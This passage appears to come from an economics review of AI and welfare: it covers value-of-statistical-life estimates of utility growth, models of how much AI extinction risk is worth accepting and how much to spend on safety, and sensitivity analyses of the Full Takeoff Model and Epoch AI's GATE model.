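Wentworth preferred to value today's output at old prices. That creates the opposite problem, as Riedel showed with transistors. One transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and factories now make almost 10^21 of them a year. At the 1949 price, they would be worth almost 10^24 dollars, vastly more than everything else in the world economy. Trammell objected that inventing a way to make caviar cheaply and a car that runs on it could greatly raise GDP at old prices without changing life very much.

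Trammell and Jones infer welfare from the value of a statistical life (VSL) instead of adding up goods. The VSL is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year for a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, their VSL is $10 million.

Let W be the utility someone expects from the rest of their life, and u' the extra utility from one more dollar of spending.

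- Death costs a person W. Dividing by u' converts this into dollars, so VSL = W/u'.
- Therefore W = VSL · u', and the growth rate of W is the growth rate of VSL plus the growth rate of u'.
- A person can spend a dollar now or save it at interest rate i. If they discount the future at rate ρ, they are content with their saving only when u' falls at the rate i − ρ.
- Therefore growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + ρ − i.

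If VSL grows by 6% a year, time preference is 1% and the interest rate is 4%, lifetime utility grows by 3% a year. Inflation makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to VSL growth and the interest rate. The formula assumes nothing about which goods exist or how preferences change with income, but it does assume that savers can buy fair annuities, which pay survivors a higher return to offset the risk of dying. Without annuities, estimated utility growth would be about one percentage point a year higher.

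### American lives since 1940

Trammell and Jones apply the formula to the United States in preliminary slides from March 2026. They set time preference at 1% and use the return on Treasury bills plus one percentage point as the interest rate. They add the percentage point because investors accept a lower return on Treasury bills, which are very safe and easy to sell. The figures are annual percentages.

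| Period | Growth of VSL | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Growth of 2.3% a year for 84 years raises lifetime utility about sevenfold. A different calculation, in which the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, gives a fivefold increase.

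By the standard method, which passes consumption growth through a fixed utility function, welfare has roughly doubled. One version uses u = ln(c/1,000), so a rise in consumption from $8,000 to $50,000 multiplies utility by only 1.9. Trammell and Jones suggest that this method misses new and better goods, which keep raising the maximum possible utility. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man of the 1830s, died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today, but he couldn't buy them because they didn't exist yet.

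There is some reason for caution about these gains, because all of the sevenfold rise comes before 1980, and lifetime utility then falls by about a fifth. The VSL figures up to 1980 come from Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who applied one method to census data on young men. The 2024 figure of $13.7 million is an official Department of Transportation value. In an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell worried that little could be learned from combining the two sources, because different methods produce such different values. The apparent decline since 1980 may therefore be a result of the change in source.

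The interest rate matters even more. Raising it by one percentage point lowers annual utility growth by the same amount, which cuts the final figure by more than half over 84 years. The table uses the VSL series that rises in proportion to income.

| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | 1.0 |
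| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

If the interest rate is about one percentage point higher, the gap between the new method and the standard one almost disappears. Financial market data don't establish which rate is right. In March, Trammell and Jones were still working on how to adjust for risk, and noted that some estimates from finance would make utility growth negative.

The result also depends on the income elasticity of VSL, which is the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Estimates range from 0.7 to 1.5. The slides give a 1.3-fold rise in lifetime utility with an elasticity of 0.7, the 5.1-fold rise with an elasticity of 1, and a 21-fold rise with 1.3.

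This spread is probably too wide. For such a small change in the elasticity to produce it, income must have risen about a hundredfold since 1940, which is possible only if the income figure includes inflation. Inflation should raise VSL in proportion to prices, whatever the elasticity. If the elasticity applied only to real income, and real income grew by 2% a year, the range would be roughly threefold to eightfold.

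Trammell and Jones released the full paper in June 2026, and it keeps the main result. It reports that lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold, whereas the conventional method shows it about doubling. It also reports that lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half if the correct interest rate were four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* (Pethokoukis, 2026) quotes the paper as describing the calculation as "just suggestive".

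Even accurate data would leave some doubt about what the formula measures, because W is the value of being alive compared with being dead. W could rise because people stopped believing in heaven or came to care more about staying alive for others. Workers may also have changed their beliefs about how dangerous certain jobs are, which would change the pay they demand even if their lives stayed the same. In his earlier post, Trammell treated the large gap between the methods as slight evidence for several such explanations, including faster growth in utility. He also checked whether the Second World War distorted the starting point, and found that lifetime utility still more than tripled between 1950 and 1980 when 1940 was left out.

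Trammell and Jones hope that VSL will capture benefits of AI that GDP misses. But an economic explosion would make their formula harder to use, because interest rates would probably be very high. If VSL grew by 42% a year and the interest rate were 40%, lifetime utility would grow by 3%. A statistician who mismeasured VSL growth as 38% would conclude that people's lives were getting worse.

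## The utility function and how much extinction risk seems worth taking

Economists can also use the value of a statistical life to weigh the gains from AI against the risk that it kills everyone. The risk is acceptable up to the point where the expected gain in wellbeing from higher consumption equals the expected loss from extinction.

US agencies value an average American life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, that is about $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times yearly consumption of $40,000. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses this ratio to calibrate its models.

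### A permanent rise in consumption for a one-time risk

Measure consumption so that it equals 1 today, and choose the units of utility so that a small rise in consumption is worth the same number of units. Death has a utility of zero, and a year of life today has a utility of 6. The CRRA function matches these facts once we add a constant to it:

- γ = 1 (logarithmic): u(c) = 6 + ln c
- γ = 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c
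- γ = 3: u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

Suppose AI would multiply consumption by k for good, with a one-time probability δ of extinction. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) · u(k) is above 6, so

largest acceptable risk = 1 − 6/u(k).

With logarithmic utility, doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.69, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.69, or about 10%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

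| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 24% | 14% | 8% |
| No limit | 100% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

Curvature hardly matters for a 10% rise in consumption, because all four utility functions have the same level and slope today. If consumption becomes unlimited, the extinction risk that seems worth taking ranges from 8% to any risk below 100%, depending on the function.

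When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption is 1/[1 + 6(γ − 1)]. At γ = 1.01 the ceiling is 106, which is high enough that the acceptable risk is still 94%. At γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, so Americans already have six-sevenths of the utility that unlimited consumption would give them. Macroeconomists commonly use values of γ between 1 and 2, the range where the acceptable risk changes fastest.

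Poorer people would also accept more risk than richer people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a 29% risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average would accept 7%.

### When to stop, and what a singularity is worth

Jones published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. In its simpler model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Write g for the growth rate, δ for the yearly risk and v(c) for the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

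δ · v(c) < g.

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

If the yearly risk is 1%, society should continue until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + ln c, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

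If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, whichever utility function it uses, because the break-even risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but comparing them shows that the function's curvature affects only when to stop. Whether to start depends only on the growth rate, the risk and today's value of life.

In the paper's richer model, AI carries a one-time extinction risk and either permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest acceptable risk.

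| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, a singularity is worth only slightly more than fast growth, because both bring utility close to its ceiling. The acceptable risks for infinite consumption are also lower than the 14% and 8% in the earlier example. AI adds less here because the economy would still grow by 2% a year without it and approach the same ceiling more slowly.

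Longer lives make a much larger difference because extra years, unlike extra consumption, do not have diminishing returns. Halving the death rate cuts the model's effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so the same yearly utility is worth a third more in total. That would justify a risk of 25% even if consumption never changed. This result also depends on the assumption that utility adds up across years. Someone who thinks a second century of life is worth less than the first would accept less risk.

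### Counting future generations

A calculation based on one person's utility leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. A total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, would object that this ignores most of what is at stake.

In the opening example, counting future people does not change the acceptable risk, provided they would all share the higher consumption and nobody would get it without AI. Counting them lowers the acceptable risk if AI only brings the gains forward. Suppose that consumption would rise a thousandfold in 50 years anyway, that AI would deliver this now, and that humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years with a constant population. People alive now with less than 50 years to live would enjoy the gain for the rest of their lives, so they would accept a risk of 54% with logarithmic utility or 14% with γ = 2. For humanity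 as a whole, the gain lasts only 50 of the 10,000 years that extinction would destroy. The acceptable risk therefore shrinks by a factor of 200, to 0.27% or 0.07%, although curvature still changes it almost fourfold.

Jones reaches a similar result in the richer model. If AI does not lengthen lives, the extinction risk worth accepting for a singularity falls to zero as the effective discount rate falls to zero.

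Total welfare can also favour the gamble. If success allowed ten times as many people to live as well as people do today, and nothing else could achieve this, a total utilitarian would accept a 90% risk whatever the value of γ. A similar result appears when Jones combines a very low discount rate with longer lives. With γ = 2, the longer lives raise the acceptable risk for a singularity from 3% to 91%. But the 91% figure assumes the death rate would stay at 1% a year forever without AI. If ordinary medical progress would eventually halve it too, most of the extra value would disappear.

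These calculations also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify more caution.

### If new goods raise the ceiling

All of these results apply one fixed utility function to total consumption. If AI leads to new goods that raise the ceiling on utility, as Trammell and Jones think past innovations did, functions with a fixed ceiling understate the gains.

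With γ = 2, unlimited consumption raises utility from 6 to 7. If new goods also doubled the ceiling to 14, the largest acceptable risk would rise from 14% to 1 − 6/14, or 57%. If AI repeated the estimated fivefold rise in American lifetime utility since 1940, the largest acceptable risk would be 80%. That estimate is too uncertain for these numbers to guide policy, but they illustrate the size of the effect. New goods would raise the acceptable risk much less if people would eventually invent them without AI.

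The fixed functions also give strange results at low consumption. With γ = 2, utility is negative below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. The threshold is about $11,000 with γ = 3 and about $100 with logarithmic utility. Taken literally, the two more cautious functions (γ = 2 and γ = 3) imply that a large part of humanity would be better off dead. That is hard to believe, and if these functions work so badly for poorer people alive today, there is little reason to trust them at a thousand times today's consumption.

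### What to pay for a lower risk

Society can also spend money to make AI safer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. They focus on scenarios in which AI takes over the main decisions in society. In the best scenario, AI shares human goals and the economy grows about as fast as computing power, which they put at 20–30% a year. In the others, misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, such as extinction at the time of the takeover or later.

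They find that the planner would pay a lot to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to build such AI if the risk cannot fall to zero. Only unbounded utility overturns their baseline result, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. This slightly overstates the contrast between bounded and unbounded utility, since a planner with a bounded function and γ = 1.01 would accept almost as much risk as one with logarithmic utility. But their conclusion about paying for safety depends less on the utility function than their conclusion about whether to build the technology.

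Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. He also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

In his model, extinction risk depends on the share of GDP, x, that society spends on safety each year:

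δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ0 + φ · δ0 · e^(−αx).

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over the next decade, half of it is avoidable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

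When Jones changes one assumption at a time, optimal spending ranges from 5.9% of GDP, if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, to 29.5%, if society also cares about as many future people as are alive today. He then draws the parameters at random ten million times.

| | Baseline ranges | Modest concern for future people | Initial risk of up to 10% instead of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimal spending | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% | 20.7% |
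| Draws with spending of at least 1% of GDP | 65% | 84% | 87% |
| Draws with no spending | 33% | 15% | 13% |

Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it.

These draws vary the parameters but keep the equations fixed. Changing the equations in the baseline case has a fairly small effect on optimal spending. Jones uses γ = 2. With the same value of life, logarithmic utility gives an optimum of about 18% of GDP and γ = 3 gives about 14%. If the avoidable risk falls in proportion to 1/(1 + 10x), which also halves it when spending totals one year's GDP, the optimum is about 12%. Curvature matters little here because the value of life is based on what people pay for safety today, so the calculation doesn't require valuing enormous consumption.

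The share of draws in which spending nothing is optimal is less robust, because it depends on Jones's exponential formula, in which the first dollar has only a limited effect. If the first dollars were extremely effective, for example because nobody had yet tried the cheapest precautions, spending nothing would never be optimal.

One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion. Jones says in an article by his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), that he can't give the exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

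### Could faster growth make extinction less likely?

Jones's models of AI adoption assume that there is no extinction risk if technology stops advancing, which may be wrong if dangerous technologies already exist. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start by assuming that the hazard rate, the probability of extinction per year, depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is then the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent at that level, added up over all levels.

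Suppose humanity must go through a century of progress with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. At normal speed, the cumulative hazard is 0.1, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. At double speed, the dangerous period lasts only 50 years, and the chance of survival is 95.1%. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, extinction is eventually certain, so faster progress cannot make it more likely. In this model, stopping progress is the worst choice because it makes today's hazard permanent.

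This doesn't explain why technology should ever become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. If A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, then

consumption = A · x, and hazard rate = δ̄ · A^α · x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard rate for a given x. But β is larger than α, so a richer society can lower the hazard rate without consuming less than before.

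A poor society values extra consumption highly and accepts the danger. As people get richer, consumption loses value relative to survival, and the planner starts to cut x. The hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution. If technology grows at rate g and γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls each year by

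g · (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1).

With their illustrative values (g = 2%, α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5), it falls by 0.4% a year, and the chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

Indefinite survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and the other values unchanged, the hazard rate eventually falls roughly as 1 divided by the number of years elapsed. That is too slow, since the chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 10,000 is only about one in ten, as is the chance of surviving from year 10,000 to year 100,000. The planner keeps accepting danger because rising consumption adds to utility without limit.

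In an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020, risk depended on consumption. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the worst dangers more plausibly come from technology, and that without the link to consumption the model gives no strong reason to expect those dangers to shrink. The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection.

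### Other hazard functions

The case for speed weakens when safety does not keep up with technology. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexamples, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)², which falls on a fixed schedule regardless of technology. The chance of survival is about 14% if technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, but zero if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5. This could describe a world in which AI capabilities accelerate but the institutions that control them do not.

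Developing new technology may also be dangerous in itself. To represent this, they multiply the hazard rate by (dA/dt)^ζ, where dA/dt is the speed of progress. Without any safety policy, moving through the same range of technology twice as fast multiplies the total risk in that range by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 0.5, the risk falls by 29%. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, which is what Jones's models of AI risk implicitly assume. If ζ is 2, the risk doubles.

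An optimal safety policy makes faster progress look better. Once the planner has started to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 3 when β and γ are both 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this benefit because it assumes that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way at the time. That is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy. They also assume that governments respond optimally, and a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result.

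Both kinds of danger probably exist, in which case the safest speed lies between stopping and racing. Suppose existing technology causes a hazard of 0.1% a year and development adds 0.025% a year at today's speed, rising with the square of the speed (ζ = 2). If humanity moves m times as fast as today through what would have been a century of progress, total risk is roughly

10%/m + 2.5% · m.

This risk is lowest at twice today's speed. If development instead adds 0.4% a year at today's speed, the second term becomes 40% · m, and the safest speed is half of today's. In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Whether it is above or below the current rate depends on how the danger of existing technology compares with the danger of developing more, and neither can be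 derived from the model.

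## Sensitivity analysis inside one takeoff model

Modellers who doubt their numbers usually change them and run the model again, which is called sensitivity analysis. Jones used ten million random draws to study safety spending, and Tadepalli used 200,000 to study the intelligence explosion. Sensitivity analysis matters most for large takeoff models, which combine many of the equations from earlier sections and can have dozens of parameters.

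### Three ways to vary the numbers

A deliberately simple model shows how the usual tests work. Suppose that automating every task takes G orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computing power than automating the first significant share of tasks. If computing power grows by r orders of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts

T = G/r years.

Let G be 2 or 6 and r be 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely.

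| | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| G = 2 | 2 years | 1 year |
| G = 6 | 6 years | 3 years |

The simplest test changes one parameter at a time and holds the others at their default values, so the result depends on those defaults. Doubling r shortens takeoff by one year if the default for G is 2, and by three years if it is 6.

A Monte Carlo analysis draws all the parameters at random and runs the model once for each set of draws. This gives a distribution of outcomes, here with an average of three years, but does not show which parameter causes the spread.

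Sobol indices divide the variance of the outcomes among the parameters. The first-order index is the share of variance that one input accounts for on its own, according to *Sensitivity Analysis*, the documentation of a food-systems model. For G, it is

variance of the average T at each value of G / variance of T.

The average is 1.5 years when G is 2 and 4.5 years when G is 6, and the variance of these two averages is 2.25. The variance of all four outcomes is 3.5, so the index for G is 2.25/3.5, or 64%. The index for r is 29%. The remaining 7% is an interaction, which arises because the effect of r depends on G. Adding the interaction to each parameter's own effect gives total indices of 71% for G and 36% for r.

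Climate policy modelers have used such methods for years. *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (2013) recommends identifying which inputs have the most influence, how much their interactions matter, and which way the output changes when several inputs vary together. Estimating Sobol indices takes many model runs, so Friedl, Kübler and colleagues (2021) built a fast statistical approximation of their climate-economy model and used it to estimate the indices.

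### A narrow range around the wrong equation

Now suppose that better evidence narrows G to between 3.6 and 4.4 and r to between 0.9 and 1.1. Moving one parameter at a time to either end of its range changes the length of takeoff by about 0.4 years. If every value in these ranges is equally likely, the middle 95% of Monte Carlo draws lie between 3.4 and 4.7 years, and the Sobol indices attribute about half of the variance to each parameter. By these tests, the length of takeoff looks fairly certain.

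The equation assumes that the speed of progress is constant. Suppose instead that the first order of magnitude takes a year and each later one takes 30% less time than the last, because AI speeds up research. Four orders of magnitude then take 2.5 years. If each one takes 30% longer than the last, because ideas get harder to find, they take 6.2 years. The original equation cannot produce either figure with these parameters. Observing the first order of magnitude would not show which case applies, since it takes a year in all of them.

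The Sobol indices would still account for 100% of the variance, because they divide up the variation in the model's own output, and an equation that is wrong in every run adds nothing to that variation. If a modeller made the change in speed a third parameter, the tests would detect its influence, but only someone who already doubted the equation would think of adding that parameter.

### The Full Takeoff Model

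Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three CES production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and depends on the level of automation and on general productivity.

The three functions feed one another. Output of goods pays for chips and research, and research makes chips and algorithms more efficient. The extra effective compute allows larger training runs, and the resulting AI automates more tasks in all three functions. The modeller sets the paths of human labour and general productivity in advance.

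Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* mostly measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020.

Under the CES form, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. The task formula from earlier would give the same limit if σ were two-thirds and cognitive labour earned half of all income. Davidson made research depend less on physical inputs than goods production does. He reasoned that billions of copies of the smartest people, running at 100 times normal speed, could greatly accelerate research but could not increase the supply of goods by nearly as much with existing technology.

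The Monte Carlo analysis gave a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045, counting only runs in which AGI arrived before 2100. Davidson's best guess for each parameter gave a takeoff of about 3.5 years, with AGI by 2040.

### What an expert reviewer doubted

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* contains a detailed expert review of the model. The reviewer considered the model close to the best this kind of analysis can do, but warned that its assumptions about functional form "could just be completely off". They compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft.

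The reviewer identifies the "FLOP gap" as probably the most important input. FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps computers perform, and the gap is the ratio of the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks to the amount needed to automate 20% of them. Davidson's best guess for this ratio was 10,000. The reviewer also found the results very sensitive to whether AI developers can make up for less training compute by using more compute to run the model.

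The reviewer criticised the sensitivity analysis for changing one parameter at a time while holding the rest at their defaults. A better test would average the effect of each parameter, and each pair of parameters, over the possible values of the others. The reviewer also asked how strongly each parameter correlated with the results across the Monte Carlo runs.

None of these tests would address the reviewer's objection to the equation for effective compute. The equation multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. The reviewer cited a comparison of the transformer, the neural-network design that modern language models use, with the older LSTM design. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power raised to the power 0.18, so going from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would multiply that advantage by about 150. If three more advances of this kind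 arrived before AGI, the equation could understate the effect of better algorithms by a factor of several million. One comparison of two designs is weak evidence for such a large number, but the later finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms improved faster for large training runs is consistent with the objection.

The reviewer doubted the model's structure because new algorithmic tricks that the equations cannot represent might make takeoff much faster than Davidson forecast. The reviewer also doubted the parameters, and thought takeoff might be slower than forecast if the equations were right. Davidson had averaged several estimates of the FLOP gap that the reviewer considered lower bounds, and the largest lower bound is more informative than the average.

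### A result that came from the code

A later critic found that the model responds strangely to some changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as Davidson thought, but keeps his estimate for 20% automation. This raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP, and the ratio between the two requirements from 10^4 to 10^7. In the model, investors then rush into AI about two and a half years earlier, although nothing about the easy tasks has changed.

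The critic traced this to a few lines of code. Write R for the compute needed for full automation and u for the seventh root of the FLOP gap. The code sets the other requirements as follows:

- 50% of tasks: R/u^4
- 20%: R/u^7
- 10%: R/u^8.5
- 5%: R/u^9.5

A wider gap therefore stretches the whole curve, including the part below 20%. These formulas give the following requirements.

| Share of cognitive tasks automated | Best guess | Hardest tasks 1,000 times harder |
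|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 FLOP | 10^29.5 FLOP |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

In the model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can automate 6% of tasks. Making the hardest tasks harder cuts the compute needed to automate that 6% by a factor of about ten.

The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20% no longer depended on the gap above it, and compared the two versions. In the table's second case, which reverses the first, 20% automation still takes 10^32 FLOP, but a clever trick then allows the remaining automation with almost no extra compute.

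| Change in beliefs | Result | Original code | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks 1,000 times harder | Investors wake up | 2.5 years earlier | No change |
| | Length of takeoff | 8.6 years | 11 years |
| Hardest tasks hardly harder than the 20% level | Investors wake up | 3 years later | No change |
| | AGI arrives | Just over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| | Length of takeoff | Just over 9 months | 0.1 years longer |

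In both versions, the length of takeoff depends mostly on the gap, which supports the reviewer's view that the gap is a crucial input. The dates are less robust. In a sensitivity test on the original code, the gap's effect on early investment would have looked like a finding about AI, when it actually came from a rule for filling in a curve.

Davidson's reason for this rule was that if tasks above the 20% level are close together in difficulty, those below it probably are too. The critic accepted that the rewritten code had the opposite fault of making the two parts of the curve completely independent. But Davidson's rule does not match his own expectations well. He thought the step from about 1% to 20% automation would be at least roughly as large as the step from 20% to 100%. By default, his code multiplies the compute required by about 77 for the first step and by 10,000 for the second.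 When the critic adjusted the rewritten curve to fit Davidson's stated view, AGI arrived a little over two years sooner.

The critic also questioned one of the report's main lessons, that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI if AGI is equally hard to build. The model gives this result because a wider gap lets partial automation start sooner, which speeds up AI research. But the result holds only if the other parameters stay fixed, and whatever makes tasks hard to automate might also make AI a poor substitute for people in research. The critic therefore widened the gap to 10^7, lowered σ in research from 0.67 to 0.44 and removed the trade-off between training and running compute. With these changes, takeoff was slower and AGI arrived later.

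### Davidson's answers

In an online discussion of the report, Davidson conceded that the model leaves out several things. It has no data costs, does not derive investment from firms' expected profits, and moves people to new tasks the moment AI takes over their old ones. He thought that delays in moving people would slow takeoff, but less in AI research than in the wider economy, because he did not expect AI to replace whole research jobs one at a time.

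He defended the Jones-type equation that turns research spending into progress as the best available. Because the historical relationship might break down, he gave the returns to research a wide range in the Monte Carlo analysis. This range covers cases where research becomes much less or more productive, but every draw still uses the same equation.

Davidson's simulations did not include sudden jumps in capability, so he raised his own probability of a very fast takeoff by 5 to 10 percentage points to allow for them. That is reasonable, but the adjustment is a personal judgement that more simulations could not have produced.

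### How GATE joins compute, automation and the economy

*GATE* (2025) presents an Epoch AI model that fills one of these gaps by making investment respond to its expected benefits. Epoch AI describes the model's core as an automation feedback loop. Investment increases the effective compute for training and running AI, which lets AI do more tasks. Output then rises, and part of it is reinvested in AI.

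An imaginary planner chooses how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner maximises CRRA utility over time and, by default, knows exactly how automation will unfold.

Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of three things:

Y = A · W^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ.

K is capital, F is a resource in fixed supply, such as land, and A is general productivity. W is the combined work of people and "digital workers", which GATE calculates with a CES function over tasks. Users can change the model's numbers, but not most of its equations.

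| Part of the model | Fixed form | What users can change |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | The automated share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, up to 100% | Where the line starts and ends |
| Tasks | CES, always complements | σ, from 0.17 to 0.83 (default 0.61) |
| Output | Cobb-Douglas | α, and the weight μ of the fixed resource, from 0 to 0.3 (default 0) |
| Chips and algorithms | Jones-type research equations that slow towards a ceiling | Returns to research and the height of the ceiling |
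| Displaced workers | All move to other tasks at once, or none do | Which of the two |
| General productivity | Constant | Nothing about its growth |

Epoch notes that the framework could accommodate any automation curve, and the choice of curve affects the results. Suppose, as an invented example, that automation starts at 10^28 FLOP and is complete at 10^36. At 10^32 FLOP, the straight line puts the automated share at 50%. A curve that rises with the square of the distance from the start, measured on a log scale, has the same start and end points but puts the share at 25%. With the default σ, unlimited digital workers on the automated tasks and capital held fixed, output would be 3.1 times its original level under the straight line and 1.6 times under the squared curve. Changing the start and end points cannot turn one curve into the other.

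GATE has an optional setting for uncertainty about automation, but it covers little of this. The planner considers several possible automation curves, which all match the true curve exactly until they level off. The true curve always reaches full automation, so the setting represents investors' worry that automation will stall, but not an actual stall.

### Explosive growth across the add-ons

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, June 2025) reports what Epoch learned from running the model. With default parameters, growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30% a year, required AI to automate about 50–70% of tasks. Even with much stricter bottlenecks between tasks, growth typically still accelerated a lot.

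They thought the default results, including 23% growth in 2027, were too aggressive to be plausible, so they switched on three add-ons together. The first makes investors undervalue research, the second gives a 50% chance that automation cannot go beyond 30% of tasks, and the third keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three on, growth was 12% a year at 40% automation and still became explosive around full automation.

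The result for full automation is robust within the model because nothing in the production function is scarce once AI can do every task. Digital workers and capital can both multiply, and μ is zero by default. The three add-ons do not change this. If μ were 0.1 and people invested a constant share of output, the growth rate would halve by the time workers and capital had multiplied a thousandfold. If μ were 0.3, it would fall to an eighth, though growth could still be very fast for a while.

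The result for partial automation is less robust, because the effect of the bottlenecks' strength depends on how workers move between tasks. The following table shows output after AI takes over 30% of tasks, calculated with GATE's production function. Digital workers on those tasks are unlimited, capital is unchanged, and output starts at 1.

| σ between tasks | Displaced workers move | Displaced workers do not move |
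|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (default) | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| 0.17 (lowest allowed) | 1.32 | 1.05 |

Either change alone leaves a gain of about a third or more, but together they reduce it to 5%. Under the two strictest settings, automating 70% of tasks would raise output by only 17%. The test with all three add-ons switched on does not cover this combination, because it includes workers who do not move but leaves σ at its default. A σ of 0.17 is probably too low, but Jones and Tonetti's preferred 0.3 is much closer to it than to the default.

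GATE's least plausible prediction is that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when the paper put actual investment in compute at around $200 billion a year. Making investors undervalue research barely changed the 2025 figure. Adding doubts about automation lowered it from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above actual investment.

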